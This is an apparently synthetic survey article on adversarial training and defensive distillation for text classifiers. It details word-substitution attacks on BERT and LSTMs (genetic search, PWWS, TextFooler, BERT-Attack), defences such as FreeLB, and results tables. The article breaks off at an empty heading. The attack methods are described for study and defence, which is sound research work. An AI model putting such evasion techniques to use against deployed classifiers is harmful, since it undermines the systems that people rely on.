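# Adversarial training and defensive distillation for text classifiers, and their weakness against word substitution

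## Word substitution attacks on text classifiers

Adversarial training and defensive distillation are methods for making a neural network harder to fool. Researchers devised both for image classifiers and later applied them to text classifiers, which sort texts into classes such as positive and negative film reviews, news topics, or real and fake news. Adversarial training trains a network on inputs designed to mislead it. Defensive distillation trains a second network of the same size on the softened output probabilities of the first. A common test of such defences on text is the word substitution attack, in which an attacker replaces some words with near-synonyms until the classifier's answer changes.

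Researchers working on text use "adversarial training" for two different methods. Embedding-perturbation training shifts word vectors in a harmful direction and trains the network on the shifted vectors. Adversarial data augmentation adds complete adversarial texts to the training set. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compares eleven defences and treats these as separate methods.

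### From words to probabilities

A neural network computes with numbers, so a text classifier starts by looking up a vector of real numbers for each word, called the word's embedding. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) used a film-review classifier with 300 numbers per word. They took the vectors from GloVe, a public collection computed from which words occur near each other in large bodies of text, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors.

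The later layers of the network combine the embeddings and end in one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose a review gets a logit of 2.0 for "negative" and 0.5 for "positive". The softmax converts these to probabilities of 82% and 18%, so the classifier labels the review "negative". Adding the same amount to both logits would change nothing, because the probabilities depend only on the gap between them. An attacker who wants the label "positive" has to push that gap from 1.5 to below zero.

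Training reduces a quantity called the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the example the loss is 0.20 if the review really is negative and 1.70 if it is positive. The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights shows how to adjust the weights. One can also hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to a word's embedding. This gradient has one entry for each number in the embedding, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that number went up slightly. For a small shift $\delta$ of the embedding $e$,

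$$L(e+\delta) \approx L(e) + \delta \cdot \nabla_e L .$$

With a gradient of (0.5, −2) and a shift of (0.1, −0.1), the loss rises by about 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25. Of all shifts of a given short length, the one along the gradient raises the loss the most. The estimate can be badly wrong for long shifts.

### Adversarial examples in images and in text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it, even though the model classified the original correctly and a person would treat the two alike. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the effect in image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the change that maximised the network's prediction error, and found that a barely perceptible change was enough to cause a misclassification. The same change could fool a second network trained on a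 different part of the data.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a fast method for making adversarial examples. It takes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, keeps only the signs, and moves each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. In their demonstration, the network labels the altered picture of a panda a gibbon with high confidence. OpenAI later used this example to introduce the subject. The ε in that picture was .007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

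Such small steps suffice because their effects add up across many inputs. If a unit multiplies $n$ inputs by weights of average size $m$, then shifting every input by ε in the worst direction changes the unit's output by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = .007, the output changes by 10.5, although no pixel has visibly changed. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so the direction of the shift matters as well as its size.

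This method does not carry over directly to text. Words are discrete, so the only thing that might be close to "terrible" is another word. An attacker can compute the gradient for the embedding of "terrible" and shift the embedding along it, but the shifted vector is hard to map to any valid word, as Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) note in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. An attacker who submits texts to a classifier cannot submit the vector itself.

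A reader can also notice every replaced word in a text, and one word can reverse what a sentence means. Alzantot and colleagues add that swapping every word for its neighbour in the embedding space, the closest analogue of shifting every pixel, would produce sentences that look odd to a reader. Attacks on text therefore aim to preserve meaning rather than stay invisible. Li, Xu and colleagues require that the classifier get the altered text wrong and that a similarity score between the original and altered texts stay above a threshold, which they set at 0.84. They use the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole text into one vector, and take the cosine of the angle between the two texts' vectors as the score.

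Attackers can also misspell words or add whole sentences. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) therefore sorts attacks into character, word and sentence levels. Misspellings are effective, but a spell-checker detects them easily. Word substitution uses correctly spelled words, and the sentence stays grammatical if the attacker picks them well.

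### How the search works

The attacker starts with a set of synonyms allowed as replacements for each word, then chooses which positions to change and which replacement to use at each. Trying every combination is infeasible, because a news item of 44 words with 50 candidates for each word has more than $50^{44}$ possible versions. Most attacks are therefore greedy. They rank the words by how much each affects the classifier's answer, then go down the ranking, keeping the most damaging replacement at each position before moving on. For the same news item this takes at most about 50 × 44 = 2,200 trials, and Li, Xu and colleagues used that formula to set their limit on queries. They also capped the share of words that an attack may change at 30% for short news items and 10% for long film reviews.

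A threat model specifies what an attacker knows and can do. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute gradients. The attacks described below assume a black-box setting, in which the attacker doesn't know the architecture, parameters, or training data, but can submit any number of texts and see the predicted class and the scores for each class. The attacker uses these scores instead of gradients to judge whether a word substitution helps. For example, if replacing "terrible" with "awful" lowers the probability of "negative" from 82% to 74%, the substitution has helped, even though the predicted class hasn't changed.

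The scores are a better guide to choosing synonyms than the gradient. Ren and colleagues compared ways of picking synonyms against a convolutional network that classified 86.55% of film reviews correctly. Random synonyms lowered its accuracy to 45.36%. Synonyms picked with the gradient formula above, using the difference between the two words' embeddings as the shift, lowered it to 37.43%. Going through the text from left to right and trying each synonym lowered it to 10.00%. On one news classifier, the gradient did worse than random choice, leaving accuracy at 72.14% rather than 67.80%. This is probably because the gradient estimate holds only near the original word, and real synonyms lie too far away.

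### Where synonyms come from

Ordinary word vectors are a poor source of synonyms for attacking a sentiment classifier, because a word's nearest neighbours can include its antonyms, which would ruin the attack. "Expensive" and "inexpensive" occur in nearly the same contexts, so they get nearly the same vector. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) listed the GloVe neighbours of "expensive" and found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the first five. They also found that the nearest neighbour of "east" was "west".

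Their remedy, counter-fitting, takes finished vectors and moves them. It measures the distance between two words as $d = 1 - \cos$, where the cosine is that of the angle between their vectors, and minimises a sum of three costs:

- for each known pair of antonyms, $\max(0,\, 1 - d)$, which pushes the two apart until their vectors stand at right angles;
- for each known pair of synonyms, $\max(0,\, d)$, which pulls them together;
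- for each pair of words that were neighbours at the start, $\max(0,\, d_{\text{new}} - d_{\text{old}})$, which discourages old neighbours from drifting apart and so keeps most of what the original vectors had captured.

Two dictionaries of word relations supplied the 12,802 known antonym pairs and 31,828 known synonym pairs for a vocabulary of about 76,000 words. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs rated by people for similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between the GloVe vectors and the human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58. Some near neighbours are still not synonyms. For example, "BBC" is among the five nearest neighbours of "British".

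Attackers can also find substitutes in WordNet, a lexical database of English, or use a language model to generate words that fit the sentence. These sources give different lists for the same word, so a defender who prepares for one list may face substitutions that aren't on it.

### Measuring an attack

Three measures recur in nearly every experiment on these defences: clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and attack success rate. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 test texts correctly before any attack, its clean accuracy is 90%. If an attacker then changes its answer on 63 of those 90 texts, 27 of the 100 are still correct, so its accuracy under attack is 27%. The attack success rate is 63 out of 90, or 70%.

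*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) calculates the attack success rate using only texts that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack. Texts it already got wrong need no attack, and including them would mix the model's ordinary errors with the effect of the attack. With the success rate calculated this way, accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that fail, here 90% × 30% = 27%.

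A defence can look good on one measure and poor on another. If it cut clean accuracy from 90% to 60% and the attack's success rate from 70% to 55%, accuracy under attack would stay at 27%. The classifier would also lose a third of its correct answers on ordinary texts. A defence should therefore be compared with its base model, the same network trained on the same data without the defence, both on clean accuracy and under attack.

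Li, Xu and colleagues attacked BERT, a language model pretrained on a very large body of text and then tuned to sort news items into four topics. An attack called TextFooler cut its accuracy from 94.5% on clean text to 19.1%, with a success rate of 79.6%. They also counted the queries, which averaged 317 per text, because a model that requires more attempts is harder to attack in practice.

### The attack of Alzantot and colleagues

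One review in the study by Alzantot and colleagues begins "This movie had terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors." The classifier labeled it negative with 78.0% confidence. The attack replaced two uses of "terrible" with "horrific" and the other with "horrifying". Later in the review, it changed "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". The classifier then labeled the review positive with 59.8% confidence.

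For each swap, the attack picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in counter-fitted GloVe vectors, and takes up to eight of its nearest neighbours as candidates. It uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the surrounding words, then inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong class.

A genetic algorithm combines the swaps. It starts with 60 copies of the text, each with its own swap, and scores every copy by the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong class. The best copy survives unchanged, and new copies replace the rest. Each new copy takes every word at random from one of two parents, then receives another swap. Copies with higher scores are more likely to become parents. The process stops when a copy changes the classifier's answer, or after 20 rounds.

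Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM, a network that processes words in order, with 90% test accuracy on IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews. They drew 1,000 reviews that it classified correctly, limited each to 100 words, and allowed the attack to change at most 20% of the words. The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version that used the same swaps without the genetic search succeeded on 52% and changed 19%, so much of the attack's success came from how the search combined the swaps.

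They also attacked a classifier for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The attack could alter only the second sentence, which averages nine words, and it succeeded on 70% of 500 cases with 23% of the words changed. Replacing "runner" with "racer" in "A runner wants to head for the finish line" changed the classifier's answer from entailment to contradiction. They attribute the lower success rate to the shortness of the sentences, which leaves fewer words to attack.

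Twenty volunteers then labelled 100 of the altered reviews as positive or negative, and 92.3% of their responses matched the sentiment of the original. The study gives no figure for the same volunteers on unaltered reviews, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 7.7% is ordinary disagreement. The volunteers also compared the originals with the altered versions on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), giving an average of 2.23. The study describes this perceived difference as small, though the middle of the scale is 2.5, and later researchers have disputed whether such swaps keep the meaning. Adding altered reviews to the LSTM's training set did not make it more robust.

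### PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack

The genetic search needs thousands of queries per text. Three greedy attacks that followed need far fewer, and they became standard tests for defences.

PWWS, the attack of Ren and colleagues, finds the most damaging WordNet synonym for each word. It ranks the words by that damage, weighted by how far the probability of the correct class falls when the word is replaced with an unknown one. PWWS also swaps names of people, places and organisations for names of the same type that are common in other classes. It cut the convolutional film-review network's accuracy from 86.55% to 5.50% while replacing only 3.81% of the words. In one news headline, changing "nuclear" to "atomic" changed the predicted label from science and technology to world news. People labelled the original film reviews correctly 98% of the time and the altered versions 93% of the time,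 a comparison the earlier study lacked.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, an attack that ranks each word by how much the correct class's score falls when the word is deleted. Candidate replacements are up to 50 neighbours in counter-fitted vectors with a cosine above 0.7, and the attack discards those that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence's overall meaning too much. The attack is much weaker without the ranking. When it replaced words at the same rate but picked them randomly, BERT's accuracy on news items under attack was 80.8%, compared with 12.5% for the full method.

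BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, *BERT-ATTACK*, 2020) hides each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the correct class's logit falls. It then uses BERT as a language model to predict candidate replacements for a word. The original word stays visible during this step, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so the attack uses a dictionary to filter out antonyms for sentiment tasks.

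Li, Ma and colleagues tested their attack on a BERT classifier with 90.9% clean accuracy on film reviews and compared the result with figures for two other attacks. The figure for one of these, a genetic search, comes from only 50 reviews.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
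| BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |

BERT withstood these attacks somewhat better than older networks did. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler reduced an LSTM's accuracy to 0.3% on the same kind of reviews.

Altered texts that fool one network often fail to fool another. When Jin and colleagues gave BERT altered film reviews that had fooled a convolutional network, it classified 90.2% of them correctly. The convolutional network correctly classified 84.1% of the reviews that had fooled BERT. A stored set of texts altered to fool the base model would therefore make almost any retrained network look robust. To test a defence, an experimenter has to run the search again on the defended network, using that network's own scores to guide it.

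## Training on perturbed word embeddings to improve a classifier

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) introduced embedding-perturbation training to text classification in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They proposed it as a regulariser, a technique that discourages a network from fitting chance patterns in its training texts, so that it makes fewer errors on ordinary new ones. They knew of no earlier work that had used adversarial training to improve a text classifier. Their paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2017, a year before Alzantot and colleagues published their genetic attack.

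### From the gradient to the training loss

Because the network learns its embeddings during training, training could lower the loss on texts with shifted embeddings just by making all the embeddings larger. Multiplying every embedding by 100 and dividing the next layer's weights by 100 leaves the network's answers on unshifted texts the same, but a shift of fixed length then has only a hundredth of the effect.

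Miyato and colleagues therefore normalise the embeddings. If $v_k$ is the embedding of word $k$ and $f_k$ is that word's share of all the words in the training texts, the network uses

$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}, \quad \mathrm{E}(v) = \sum_j f_j v_j, \quad \mathrm{Var}(v) = \sum_j f_j \,(v_j - \mathrm{E}(v))^2 .$$

The formula applies to each entry of the vectors separately. Each entry then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training texts, however large the original embeddings grow.

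At each training step the method joins the normalised embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector $s$. It takes the gradient of the log probability of the correct class $y$ and steps against it:

$$g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s; \hat\theta), \qquad r = -\epsilon \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert} .$$

The weights $\hat\theta$ are a constant copy of the current weights, so training doesn't differentiate through the calculation of the shift. The minus sign makes the shift lower the probability of the correct class. Dividing by the length of $g$ gives the shift of the whole text a fixed length, the norm bound ε. Words with the largest gradients move the most, whereas Goodfellow's method for images moves each pixel by the same amount.

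The training loss for a labelled text is the sum of the ordinary loss and the loss at the shifted point:

$$-\log p(y \mid s; \theta) \; - \; \log p(y \mid s + r; \theta) .$$

### One training step in numbers

Suppose the text is "terrible acting" and each word's embedding has two numbers. The normalised embeddings are (0.5, −0.2) for "terrible" and (0.1, 0.6) for "acting", so $s$ = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.6). For simplicity, suppose the classifier computes the logit for "negative" minus the logit for "positive" as a weighted sum of these four numbers, with weights $w$ = (2, −2, 1, 0). The difference is then 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.5. As in the earlier example, this gives "negative" a probability of 82% and a loss of 0.20 if the text really is negative.

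For this classifier, the gradient of the log probability is $(1-p)\,w$, or about (0.36, −0.36, 0.18, 0), with a length of 0.55. If ε is 0.3, the shift $r$ is (−0.2, 0.2, −0.1, 0). "Terrible" moves to (0.3, 0.0) and "acting" to (0.0, 0.6). The gap drops to 0.6 and the probability of "negative" drops to 65%, which raises the loss to 0.44. The training loss for the text is 0.20 + 0.44 = 0.64.

By contrast, a shift of (0.2, 0.2, 0, 0.1) is just as long but leaves the gap at exactly 1.5.

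The network then updates its weights. In this classifier, each text's contribution to the update is proportional to $1-p$, which is 0.18 for the original text and 0.35 for the shifted one, so the shifted copy contributes almost twice as much. With a learning rate of 1 and the embeddings held fixed, the weights become about (2.20, −2.04, 1.02, 0.32). The gap rises from 1.5 to 1.80 for the original text and from 0.6 to 0.85 for the shifted one. The worst direction depends on the weights, so the shift must be recomputed for the next step.

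Miyato and colleagues chose ε for each dataset by testing it on held-out training texts. For film reviews, they report that 5.0 works very well. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a review of average length (239 words), moves each word's embedding by about 0.32, while a typical normalised embedding with 256 entries has a norm of 16.

### Virtual adversarial training

The shift above depends on the correct label, so the method can't use unlabelled texts, which are far easier to collect. Virtual adversarial training removes the label. It compares the probabilities that the network gives before and after the shift, and penalises the difference between them. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

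$$\mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they diverge. In the example above, the probabilities changed from 82% and 18% to 65% and 35%, a divergence of 0.07. The calculation doesn't involve whether the text is really negative.

Finding the worst shift needs one extra trick. With no shift the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient there is zero as well and gives no direction. The method first adds a small random vector $d$ and takes the gradient at $s + d$:

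$$g = \nabla_{s+d}\, \mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot \mid s; \hat\theta) \,\big\|\, p(\cdot \mid s+d; \hat\theta)\big], \qquad r = \epsilon \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert} .$$

This amounts to one round of the power method, a standard procedure for finding the direction in which a function curves most steeply. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) developed the general method in *Virtual Adversarial Training* and tested it on images. They say that approximating the gradient of this loss takes no more than two forward and backward passes through the network.

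Training to reduce the divergence makes the network's predictions change little when a text's word embeddings are slightly perturbed, whether or not the text is labelled. This alone doesn't make the predictions correct, so training still requires the ordinary loss on labelled texts.

### Results on five datasets

Miyato and colleagues first trained an LSTM with 1,024 units as a language model, to predict the next word, on the labelled and unlabelled texts of each dataset. Their base model used this pretraining and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the embeddings during training. They tuned the dropout rate separately for every method, so the base model wasn't put at a disadvantage by a rate that suited the other methods.

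The IMDB film reviews come with 25,000 labelled training reviews, 50,000 unlabelled ones and 25,000 test reviews. These are the error rates on the test reviews, all unaltered:

| Training method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Base model without normalised embeddings | 7.33% |
| Base model | 7.39% |
| Random shifts, labelled reviews | 7.20% |
| Random shifts, labelled and unlabelled reviews | 6.78% |
| Adversarial | 6.21% |
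| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% |
| Adversarial and virtual adversarial | 6.09% |
| Virtual adversarial, bidirectional LSTM | 5.91% |
| Adversarial and virtual adversarial, bidirectional LSTM | 6.02% |

Virtual adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 92.61% to 94.09%, which is about 370 more correct reviews out of 25,000. The best earlier result was 94.06%, from a network that reads each review in both directions. Sampling error on a test set of this size is about 0.15 percentage points, which is much smaller than the gain over the base model but too large to distinguish the better adversarial variants from one another or from that earlier result.

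The rows with random shifts are a control, in which Miyato and colleagues replaced the adversarial shifts with random ones of scaled length to test whether any noise would lower the error. With only labelled reviews, random shifts lowered the error by 0.19 points and adversarial shifts by 1.18. With unlabelled reviews included, the reductions were 0.61 and 1.48 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the direction of the shift, and random noise mostly cancels out, as it does in images. However, random noise and extra text together give about two fifths of the gain from virtual adversarial training.

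The other four datasets were Elec (Amazon reviews of electronics), RCV1 (Reuters news in 55 topics), Rotten Tomatoes (short excerpts from film reviews) and DBpedia (Wikipedia pages in 14 categories). DBpedia has no unlabelled texts. The figures are again test error rates:

| Dataset | Base model | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elec | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% | 5.40% |
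| RCV1 | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% | 6.97% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% | 16.6% |
| DBpedia | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% | – |

Adversarial training reduced the error on every dataset, but virtual adversarial training made the classifier worse on Rotten Tomatoes, which has 9,596 labelled excerpts averaging 20 words. The researchers supplemented these with nearly 8 million unlabelled Amazon reviews, and each training step used 512 unlabelled texts and 64 labelled ones. They suspect that the penalty on unlabelled texts outweighed the ordinary loss, making the network more stable but less accurate.

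The training also changed the embeddings. Antonyms are often close together in ordinary word vectors, and in the base model "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good". It was sixth after training with random shifts, 19th after adversarial training and 21st after virtual adversarial training. "Good" fell from fourth to 36th among the neighbours of "bad". Mrkšić and colleagues had used dictionaries to separate antonyms. Here the sentiment labels had much the same effect, because the loss at the shifted point would be high if a small shift could turn "good" into "bad". The separation is milder than in counter-fitting, and the cosine distance between the two words rose from 0.36 to 0.46.

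### The disclaimer about defence

In work on images, adversarial training had served both as a regulariser and as a defence. For text, Miyato and colleagues proposed their method exclusively as a regulariser, writing that it was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because a perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word and the attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer.

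Later experiments in which this kind of training fails to stop word swaps therefore don't refute any claim by Miyato and colleagues. Miyato and colleagues also didn't show that the training must fail, since they never tested the trained networks on texts with substituted words. An attacker who replaces a word changes the network's input from one word's embedding to another's. If the distance between the two embeddings is less than ε, the training has in principle covered the change, whether or not the attacker can reach the embedding layer. The disclaimer leaves open how often the distance is that small.

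### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

A single gradient step is a shortcut for a harder problem. In its general form, adversarial training looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X + \delta),\, y\big)\Big],$$

where $X$ stands for the embeddings of a text, δ for the perturbation, $f_\theta$ for the network, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the training texts. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any shift within the norm bound can cause. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to make that highest loss as low as possible. Unlike the loss of Miyato and colleagues, this objective has no separate term for the unshifted text.

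In the two-word example the gradient points the same way everywhere, so one step finds the worst shift exactly. In a real network the direction changes along the way, and a long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha \, \frac{\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(X+\delta_t), y)}{\lVert \nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(X+\delta_t), y) \rVert}\right) .$$

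The projection Π leaves δ unchanged if its length is at most ε and otherwise shrinks it to length ε. With ε = 0.3 and α = 0.2, two steps in the same direction would give δ a length of 0.4, so the projection shrinks it to 0.3. Each step moves δ in a direction that increases the loss, despite the word "descent" in the method's name.

PGD with $K$ steps needs $K$ forward and backward passes through the network for each batch of texts, while ordinary training needs one. For a large pretrained network, the extra passes take a lot of computation.

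### How FreeLB reuses the gradients

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, found a way to get more out of those passes. A backward pass that computes the gradient with respect to the embeddings can also give the gradient with respect to the weights at almost no extra cost. PGD discards the weight gradients from the intermediate steps. FreeLB ("free large-batch") keeps them and updates the weights once, using their average:

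$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau \, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(X + \delta_t),\, y\big) .$$

Here τ is the learning rate, and $\delta_0$ is a small random shift. With $K$ = 3, the network learns from three versions of each text, at increasing distances from the original, as if the batch were three times as large. The method still needs $K$ passes, so it is "free" only in comparison with PGD.

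FreeAT, an earlier method for reducing the number of forward and backward passes, updates the weights after every step of the perturbation. The perturbation is then out of date, because each step uses a gradient computed for the previous weights. FreeLB avoids this by keeping the weights fixed until the last step.

Dropout causes a similar mismatch. If each pass switches off different parts of the network, each step of the perturbation is computed on a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues therefore switch off the same parts in all $K$ passes for a batch. On RTE, a test of textual entailment, the base model scored 85.6%, FreeLB without this precaution scored 87.1%, and FreeLB with it scored 88.1%.

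### FreeLB's gains in clean accuracy

Zhu and colleagues also studied adversarial training for its effect on ordinary test texts rather than for security. They were puzzled that it had lowered image classifiers' accuracy on unaltered pictures, by as much as 10% on one standard dataset and 15% on another, whereas studies of language had found improvements.

FreeLB's main test was GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. It was applied only during fine-tuning, the short final training of a pretrained network on the task at hand. It raised the overall test score of BERT's smaller version from 78.3 to 79.4. For RoBERTa, a later network of the same type, a combination of seven models per task scored 88.8 with FreeLB, compared with 88.5 for RoBERTa's own entry on the GLUE leaderboard. These results date from September 2019, when 88.8 was the best score on the leaderboard.

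The published BERT and RoBERTa scores came from other teams' training runs, so part of such a difference could come from details of the training. Zhu and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison on several tasks, training the larger RoBERTa themselves with and without FreeLB. The table gives medians of five runs on the development sets, with the spread between runs in brackets:

| Task | Base model | FreeLB |
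|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 67.6 (1.3) | 71.1 (0.9) |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 85.6 (1.7) | 88.1 (1.2) |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 90.7 (0.5) | 91.4 (0.7) |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 96.6 (0.3) | 96.8 (0.2) |

CoLA's score is a correlation coefficient multiplied by 100, and the other scores are accuracies. The gain is clearest on CoLA, which tests grammaticality. The gain on film reviews is no larger than the spread between runs, and that task is the closest to those used in most studies of word substitution.

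The size of FreeLB's gain can depend on which baseline result is used. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, FreeLB reached 78.81%, which is 1.25 points above the 77.56% for the researchers' own RoBERTa. RoBERTa's developers had reported 78.43% for the same network, which would reduce the gain to 0.38 points.

It is less certain why training on an embedding shift that matches no word should help on ordinary texts. Zhu and colleagues argue that the training makes the loss flatter around each text, and that a flatter loss is associated with fewer errors on new texts. To check the flatness, they used 2,000 steps of PGD to search for the small shift that raised the loss most, and recorded the increase. FreeLB had the lowest median increase on all three tasks they examined. On RTE, it was 0.0003, compared with 0.0005 for the base model.

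The link between flatness and accuracy is weaker in their figures. On CoLA, the network trained with ordinary PGD had a median rise in loss about 20 times the base model's, yet it scored higher (70.8 against 69.9). On MRPC, both forms of adversarial training flattened the loss, but both networks in this comparison were half a point less accurate than the base model.

*RanAT4BIE* (2025), a paper on extracting information from biomedical text, gives another explanation. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can damage the general-purpose representations a network learned in pretraining, and training on perturbed embeddings may limit this damage. This would be consistent with the gains on pretrained networks, but it is still a hypothesis.

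### Clean accuracy in work of 2025 and 2026

In recent comparisons, FreeLB still improves accuracy, usually by less than one percentage point. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, trained three pretrained networks, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on four datasets. FreeLB had higher clean accuracy than the base model in ten of the twelve cases, tied in one and lost in one, with an average gain of about 0.4 points. PGD beat the base model in only five cases and was about 0.2 points worse on average.

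Most of the individual differences are too small to trust, because the test sets have between 1,066 and 1,821 examples and half a point is only five to nine texts. The pattern across cases is stronger evidence than any single difference, and it varies by network. FreeLB's average gain was about 0.8 points for BERT and 0.6 for RoBERTa. DeBERTa, the most accurate of the three base models on every dataset, lost 0.2 points on average because of a 1.5-point drop on MRPC.

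In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on BERT with six datasets. FreeLB beat plain fine-tuning on all six, by 0.06 to 1.86 points, and PGD did worse than plain fine-tuning on all six, by 0.25 to 0.88 points. This confirmation is only partly independent, because Yang Wang is the first author of both papers and their BERT results on MRPC are identical. The papers also differ on SST-2 film reviews, where PGD gained 1.1 points over the base model in one and lost 0.9 in the other. In both papers, a gain in clean accuracy didn't guarantee higher accuracy when the trained networks were attacked.

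*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains than the other studies, using FreeLB on Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. On SIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations, they report 82.1% accuracy with FreeLB and 52.6% for the base model. The base model is probably the reason for this 30-point gain. Wang and Lin's RoBERTa, with only 124 million parameters, scored 71.2% on SIQA without any defence. Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues describe all their models as fine-tuned on the same data, but a base score this low makes it doubtful that the base model had equivalent training, so the comparison is poor evidence about what FreeLB adds.

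Training time is now a major drawback of the method. Wang and Lin found that FreeLB took 2.2 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary training, and PGD 4.1 to 10.2 times as long. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on formal reasoning, describes a system that scored 57.53 with either FreeLB or a penalty based on KL divergence, which needs less computation. Its developers dropped FreeLB when they moved to a larger network. *Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025) describes a Bengali hate-speech classifier whose developers kept embedding perturbation but returned to a single gradient step, which halved the training time compared with PGD. They hoped perturbation would help with typos and disguised spellings in YouTube comments, a purpose closer to defence than that of Miyato and colleagues.

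## Defensive distillation and its test on text

Defensive distillation changes the labels a network learns from and leaves the inputs alone, so the defender doesn't have to compute perturbations, as in embedding-perturbation training. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed it for image classifiers in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They adapted it from ordinary distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean had devised to compress networks. A small network learns from the output probabilities of a large one and reaches similar accuracy with less computation. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size because they wanted to resist attacks, not compress the network.

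### Training on softened labels

An ordinary label puts all the probability on one class, but the output of a trained network can carry more information. For a badly written 7 that looks like a 1, a network might give 60% to "7" and 40% to "1". Another network trained on those probabilities can learn that the two digits resemble each other.

To soften the probabilities, defensive distillation divides every logit by a number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

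$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}} .$$

With $T$ = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Suppose a review gets a logit of 4 for "negative" and 1 for "positive", which gives probabilities of 95% and 5% at $T$ = 1. At $T$ = 20 the logits shrink to 0.2 and 0.05, and the probabilities become 54% and 46%. The order of the classes stays the same at any temperature, so changing $T$ in a trained network never changes the predicted class.

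The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a teacher network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 20.
2. Run the teacher on every training example at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
3. Train the distilled network, which has the same architecture, on those probabilities, again at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the distilled network to use.

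In step 3, the loss is lowest when the distilled network gives exactly the teacher's probabilities. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that ideal training would therefore just reproduce the teacher. Real training falls short of that, and they found that the distilled network withstood attacks better.

### The case made on images

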